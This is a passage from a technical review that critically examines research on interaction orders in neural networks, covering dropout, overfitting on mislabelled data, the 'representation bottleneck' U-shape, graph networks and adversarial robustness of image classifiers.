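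The proof also does not cover what the network learns, because it removes units from a fixed function. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020), written independently of Zhang's group, comes closer to covering this. It uses a different decomposition and tracks each effect separately, so the effects do not need to share a sign. Apart from a correction term, dropout at rate p multiplies the learning signal for an effect among k variables by (1 − p)^k. At a rate of 0.5, the factor is a half for one variable and a sixteenth for four.

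In networks trained on pure noise, where any effect is spurious, dropout reduced effects more when they involved more variables. But suppressing interactions can also do harm. When a document-classification task was given an extra category that depended on one new feature, the best dropout rate was 0.375. The best rate fell to 0.25 when the category depended on two new features together, and to 0.125 when it depended on three. On bicycle-rental data, where real interactions matter, the best rate was zero.

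Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured interactions in trained networks. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 reduced the interactions' average strength by 61 percent in the image classifier AlexNet, but by only 14 percent in VGG-11, another image classifier.

### Interactions on mislabelled images

To connect interactions with overfitting, Zhang, Li and colleagues gave 5 percent of the training images random wrong labels. They trained networks until the training error was almost zero, so the networks had fitted the wrong labels too. They compared the average strength of interactions between patches within correctly labelled images with the average within wrongly labelled ones.

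| Dataset | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00217 | 0.00364 | 68% |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 0.00257 | 0.00289 | 12% |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.00646 | 0.0117 | 81% |

The wrongly labelled images had stronger interactions on all three datasets, but the evidence is weak. The paper describes a sample of 10 images and 80 pairs of patches, and gives no margins of error, which matters most for the 12 percent difference. The normalization may also have contributed to the results. Zhang, Li and colleagues divided the strengths for each image by a measure of the range of the network's scores. On tasks with several categories, this was the gap between the labelled category's score and the average score of the other categories. If the network was less confident about wrongly labelled images, dividing by a smaller gap would have made their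 interactions look stronger.

Zhang, Ren and Lou later found some support for this when they followed a VGG-16 network through 256 passes over its training data. Interactions among medium and large sets of patches first weakened, then strengthened once overfitting began. This result links overfitting to the number of inputs in an interacting set, whereas the experiment with wrong labels measured only the overall strength of pairwise interactions.

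### Training against interactions

If interactions cause overfitting, penalizing them directly should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues add the average size of I(i,j), multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss. Computing this average exactly would be too slow, so they draw two separate groups, A and B, each with 5 percent of a layer's units. They treat each group as one player, choose a random context S from the other units, and penalize the square of Δv(A,B,S).

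Unlike the original penalty, the approximation also discourages interactions that vary with context, even when they average out to zero. If a pair has an interaction of 2 in half its contexts and −2 in the other half, I(i,j) is zero and adds nothing to the original penalty, but the average square is 4.

The main experiments used image networks trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, because networks trained on the full set overfitted too little. The table shows percent accuracy on test images.

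| Network | Neither method | Dropout at 0.5 | Penalty at its best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| VGG-11 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| VGG-13 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| VGG-16 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

The last column reports the best of five weights, while the dropout column uses a single rate. But for AlexNet, Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried five dropout rates, and 0.5 was the best. The position of dropout mattered more than the rate. To match the penalty, they had placed dropout before a convolutional layer, which processes local parts of an image. When they moved it before the first fully connected layer, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, accuracy rose to 69.4 percent. The penalty's lead is then only 0.6 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show whether so small a gap is reliable.

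The result for VGG-11 is stronger. None of the five dropout rates beat training without dropout, and trying dropout at other positions didn't help, so the penalty kept a lead of more than four points. The penalty also worked in ResNets, where dropout lowered accuracy in several tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a known conflict between dropout and batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values during training.

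The penalty can therefore be useful when training data is scarce, but the same experiments weaken the claim that dropout helps because it suppresses interactions. In VGG-11, dropout at 0.5 lowered both interaction strength and accuracy. In AlexNet, dropout at 0.9 left almost three times as much interaction as the mildest penalty, and accuracy was 57.0 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for the penalty. The clearest evidence comes from BERT trained on a tenth of a film-review dataset, where dropout and the mildest penalty both gave 77.1 percent accuracy, although interactions were about 140 times stronger with dropout. Dropout must also affect accuracy in other ways, and interaction strength does not reliably predict how well a network will perform.

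## What the orders show about trained networks

In the dropout experiments, overall interaction strength predicted accuracy poorly, though strength at particular orders might predict it better. In the broadest survey, a 2025 paper on the interaction bottleneck, Deng and colleagues measured interactions in image classifiers, language models such as BERT, networks that recognize objects from 3D point clouds, and small networks trained on tables of census and television data. In all of them, two inputs typically interacted strongly when almost none or almost all of the other inputs were visible, and weakly in between.

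### Strength at each order

To compare orders, Deng and colleagues use the relative interaction strength:

J^(m) = [ average of |I^(m)(i,j)| over pairs and samples ] / [ mean of these averages over all orders ]

An order of average strength has J^(m) = 1. In the three-input game, the average absolute interaction is 2/3 at order 0 and 7/3 at order 1, so J^(0) = 0.44 and J^(1) = 1.56. Taking absolute values keeps positive pairs from cancelling negative ones, but a single pair's effects in different contexts can still cancel, because I^(m)(i,j) is averaged over contexts before the absolute value is taken.

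J^(m) has a U-shape when plotted against the order. It is high below about 0.1n and above about 0.9n, and low near 0.5n. Deng and colleagues first reported this for image and tabular networks at ICLR 2022 and called it a representation bottleneck.

For the image networks in that earlier paper, they used 50 images of 256 patches each, with 200 pairs of patches per image and 100 random contexts for each pair and order. They chose only pairs at most two patches apart, because nearby patches interact more. The curves therefore show how nearby patches interact in small and large contexts, and give no direct evidence about interactions between distant parts of an image.

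### Why middle orders might be hard to learn

Deng and colleagues explain the U-shape with a theorem about training. Each training step changes the network's parameters in proportion to the gradient of its output. Because the output is a weighted sum of interactions, the gradient splits into one part for each pair and order. An order-m interaction has a weight proportional to n − m − 1 and averages over C(n−2,m) contexts. If the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, averaging them leaves little. The learning strength of order m is then proportional to

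F^(m) = (n − m − 1) / √C(n−2,m)

With 12 inputs, there is one context at order 0, 252 at order 5 and one at order 10. The learning strength at order 5 is about 0.03 times its value at order 0, and at order 10 it is about 0.09 times that value. The rise at high orders is small because these orders have small weights in the output.

The proof assumes that the gradients average to zero, have the same spread at every order, and are independent across contexts. Deng and colleagues tested the first assumption on a ResNet-18 image classifier, along the five main directions of the gradient in its first layer. After 40 passes over the training data, with half the patches visible, the averages were at most 2 percent of the spread.

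That is close to zero by ordinary standards, but the theorem requires an average much closer to zero. With 256 patches, a pair has about 10⁷⁵ contexts at the middle order, and an average of even 1 percent of the spread would be far larger than what should remain under the theorem. The check also pooled many pairs, so the average could be zero without any cancellation within a pair if the gradients for one pair mostly pointed one way and those for another pair mostly pointed the opposite way.

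The assumption of independence is even harder to accept, because two contexts that each contain 95 percent of an image are almost identical and should have similar gradients. The spread also varied, and in the main direction it was almost four times as large with 95 percent of the patches visible as with 5 percent. Deng and colleagues call such differences negligible compared with the differences in the number of contexts. This is fair for the middle orders, but the orders at the two ends have equally many contexts, so the spread matters there.

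The theorem also fits the measured curves only after n is adjusted. With n = 256, it predicts that the learning strength at order 0.05n is less than a ten-billionth of that at order 0, but measured interactions are still strong at that order. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly. But n in the theorem is the number of inputs that can be masked, and the proof doesn't involve redundancy. Because n can be adjusted, the match between the predicted and measured U-shapes is only weak evidence for the theorem.

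Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*. They point out that for 100 or more inputs, the formula gives values near zero at all but the very lowest orders, yet networks do well on problems that need larger contexts, such as predicting how proteins bind. They also object that the gradients don't follow a normal distribution, which they show, but the proof doesn't require one.

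### A U-shape without training

The measure itself includes the averaging that produces the theorem's result. Suppose v has learned nothing and gives every masked input an independent random score from the same normal distribution. Δv(i,j,S) then has the same average magnitude in every context, but I^(m)(i,j) shrinks in proportion to 1/√C(n−2,m) because random effects cancel when averaged. The table compares this function with the theorem for 12 input variables, with values scaled so that order 0 equals 1.

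| Order | Contexts per pair | Learning strength in the theorem | Interaction strength of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 |

With 100 sampled contexts per order on a 256-patch image, random scores would give a strength of about 0.1 at every measured order except the two extremes. Real networks have a more gradual U-shape, as expected if similar contexts have similar effects, so they aren't random functions. But a low J^(m) in the middle can still mean that the effects there are strong and inconsistent. Deng and colleagues take it to mean that the network has barely learned them.

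A ratio from an earlier paper by the group could separate these possibilities. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, divide the size of a pair's average effect by the average size of its effects:

D^(m) = average over pairs and samples of |average of Δv(i,j,S)| / average of |Δv(i,j,S)|

The ratio for a pair is 1 if its effect has the same sign in every context, and 0 if its positive and negative effects cancel out, however strong they are. Plotting the denominator by order would show whether middle-order effects are weak before any averaging.

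As another control, Wu and colleagues used the code released by Deng and colleagues to measure two networks before and after training: ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, an image network that connects every patch with every other. Both had the U-shape before training, on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and on the large ImageNet collection, and training changed it only slightly. Deng and colleagues report that the pattern is present by the tenth pass over the data and treat it as a product of learning. But a theorem about learning can't explain a pattern that exists before training; at most, it could explain why training preserves it.

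Wu and colleagues also studied graph networks, which process objects and the links between them, such as the atoms of a molecule. Training changed the curves of these networks a great deal. On QM8, a dataset of small molecules, an untrained network's interactions were strongest at low orders, up to 0.3n. After training, the interactions of a network called EGNN were strongest between 0.5n and 0.8n. Wu and colleagues find this plausible because groups of atoms of intermediate size determine many chemical properties. In a simulated system of moving particles, EGNN's strongest interactions shifted to still higher orders.

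These graphs had only 10 to 18 nodes, so averaging shrinks their middle orders less than it does for images. Wu and colleagues also deleted nodes instead of masking them, and counted the pair itself as part of the order. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are generally unable to learn middle orders. They also used the measure to adjust how many neighbours each node is linked to, moving that number towards the order that grows most during training. This reduced EGNN's error on the particle system from 1.39 to 0.89.

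### The comparison with human vision

In their ICLR paper, Deng and colleagues took the bottleneck as proof that networks and people rely on different visual patterns. They argue that a person recognizes little in a few scattered patches of a horse, learns a lot from a medium number, and gains almost nothing from more patches once most of the horse is visible. They claim that a network does the reverse. They support the claim about people with an illustration and report no experiment on people.

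Even if the description of people is right, it doesn't imply strong middle-order interactions. If patches are most informative when half the image is visible, their contributions rise up to that point and fall afterwards. The average interaction follows these changes, so it is positive before the halfway point, close to zero around it and negative afterwards. J^(m) could still be high there, since it uses the absolute value for each pair, but the horse example doesn't show whether it is.

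### Training networks towards chosen orders

Deng and colleagues also designed two additions to the training loss that strengthen or weaken chosen orders. Both start from a random set S₁ containing a share r₁ of the inputs and a larger set S₂ that contains S₁ and makes up a share r₂:

Δu(r₁,r₂) = average of [ v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁) ]

The factor r₂/r₁ cancels the separate effects of single inputs, which on average grow in proportion to the number of visible inputs. This leaves a weighted sum of interactions, plus a constant. With ten inputs, r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.7, the weights for orders 0 to 5 are in the ratio 1.3 : 2.7 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, and higher orders have zero weight.

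The encouraging loss strengthens these orders by training the network to classify correctly when Δu, computed for each category, replaces its usual scores. The suppressing loss weakens them by training the network to give all categories similar probabilities when it uses Δu. In experiments, the losses mainly affected orders between r₁n and r₂n, a narrower range than the weights suggest. Using the losses roughly tripled the training time.

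Deng and colleagues used these losses to train low-order, mid-order and high-order networks, and compared them with normal ones. They tested robustness with an attack that changes an input in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. The table shows the percentage of inputs that five-layer and eight-layer networks still classified correctly.

| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Television, 5 layers | Television, 8 layers |
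|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Mid-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, and the differences are large on the census data. But the training losses affect more than the interaction orders. According to the ICLR paper, the low-order networks in this test were trained to classify correctly with half their inputs masked, and the high-order ones were trained to give undecided outputs on such inputs. Training with missing inputs may itself make a network harder to fool, because it can't depend on a few columns of the table. The 2025 paper prints the same accuracies but describes different training settings, with a single penalty for the low-order networks, which makes the cause harder to identify. Deng and colleagues note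 in the earlier paper that interaction order does not fully determine robustness.

For generalization, Deng and colleagues compare the loss on training images with the loss on test images. A larger gap suggests more overfitting.

| Network | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.384 | 0.396 | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Normal | 0.580 | 0.507 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
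| High-order | 0.761 | 0.614 | 2.88 | 3.35 |

They conclude that low-order networks generalize better and high-order networks fit the training data better. The claim about fit does not hold for these image networks. The high-order networks had the same training loss as the normal ones on CIFAR-10 and a higher loss on Tiny ImageNet (0.027 against 0.016 for AlexNet). The claim about generalization depends on how it is measured. Low-order networks had smaller gaps between training and test loss, but their test accuracy was not consistently higher. In the ICLR paper, low-order AlexNet reached 87.0 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5 percent for the normal version. On Tiny ImageNet, low-order AlexNet was ahead by 2.7 points and low-order VGG-16 was slightly behind. A less confident network can have a smaller loss gap without making fewer mistakes.

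Networks trained to favor middle-order interactions came within about two percentage points of normal accuracy in every image test, and slightly exceeded it in one. Networks can therefore learn these interactions and classify well with them when the training loss encourages it. The shortage of middle-order interactions is at most a tendency of ordinary training, so "bottleneck" is a misleading name for it.

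Deng and colleagues also report that high-order networks represent more of an object's overall structure. They masked the same number of patches either at random or only around the edge of an image. High-order networks did much better when the centre was intact than when the masking was random, whereas low-order networks did about equally well or slightly worse. But the high-order networks had been trained with a penalty for confident answers on images with a random half of the patches masked. Their poor results on randomly masked images are therefore close to what they were trained to produce, and show little about structure.

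### Adversarial examples

Some evidence comes from ordinary networks, trained without these special losses. Ren and colleagues used seven network designs to measure the interactions in images before and after an attack. They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from attacked images as well as normal ones. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the attacks to have similar effects on the networks' scores.

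In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while interactions at orders below 0.5n barely changed. High-order interactions that favoured the wrong category rose at the same time. The main result also held when Ren and colleagues masked patches with zero instead of the average.

High-order interactions should be more sensitive to attacks because they are measured in larger contexts, and a context with 95 percent of the patches contains nearly all of the attack, compared with only 5 percent of it in a context with 5 percent of the patches. Ren and colleagues offer this as a theoretical explanation for the sensitivity of high orders. It may be right, but it makes the finding less informative, since almost any disturbance spread over the whole image should affect large contexts more.

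The adversarially trained ResNet-18 is the best evidence that something besides context size is involved. In the standard network, the three highest of the 11 orders measured (0.85n to 0.95n) account for 74 percent of the total change, and orders up to 0.5n account for 5 percent. In the adversarially trained network, the shares are 42 and 27 percent. Both networks received the same share of the attack at each order, so context size alone can't produce the difference. A difference in attack strength might produce some of it. In a separate test by Ren and colleagues, the changes made to images were about twice as large for the adversarially trained network. If that was also true here, the attack altered each visible patch more, so it would have had a larger effect on small contexts.

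High orders also have smaller weights in the output. In the standard network, the change at order 0.95n was 18 times as large as at 0.5n before weighting, but only 1.7 times as large after. In the adversarially trained network, the weighted change at 0.95n was about a sixth of that at 0.5n. An attack on a standard network therefore acts through a broad range of middle and high orders, and the very highest are less dominant than they appear before weighting.

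Ren and colleagues attribute the robustness of adversarially trained networks to low-order interactions that are specific to one category. If the small details of a peacock clearly indicate a peacock, an attacker can't easily use them to make the network classify the image as a bicycle. The researchers' evidence is that D^(m) is higher in these networks, especially at low orders. This shows that a pair's effect keeps its sign more often across contexts, but it doesn't directly show that other categories don't share the same details.

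They also tried to undo attacks by removing high orders. Masking a random share α of an image removes all orders above roughly (1 − α)n from the average output and reduces the weight of order 0 by about the same share. Masking 30 percent of the pixels restored the correct answer for 44 percent of the adversarial examples on the standard ResNet-18, compared with 7 percent when they masked one large square. But they filled each masked pixel with the average of the pixels around it, which also smooths away the attack. They also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so a small change might reverse it.

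All these orders count inputs, such as patches, words or table columns. In the dropout study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the order counts a network's internal units instead. A single unit in a late layer may already combine information from most of an image, so two units can depend on hundreds of patches even when every other unit in the layer is masked. Low orders could therefore dominate among internal units while the inputs of the same network show a U-shape, without contradiction.
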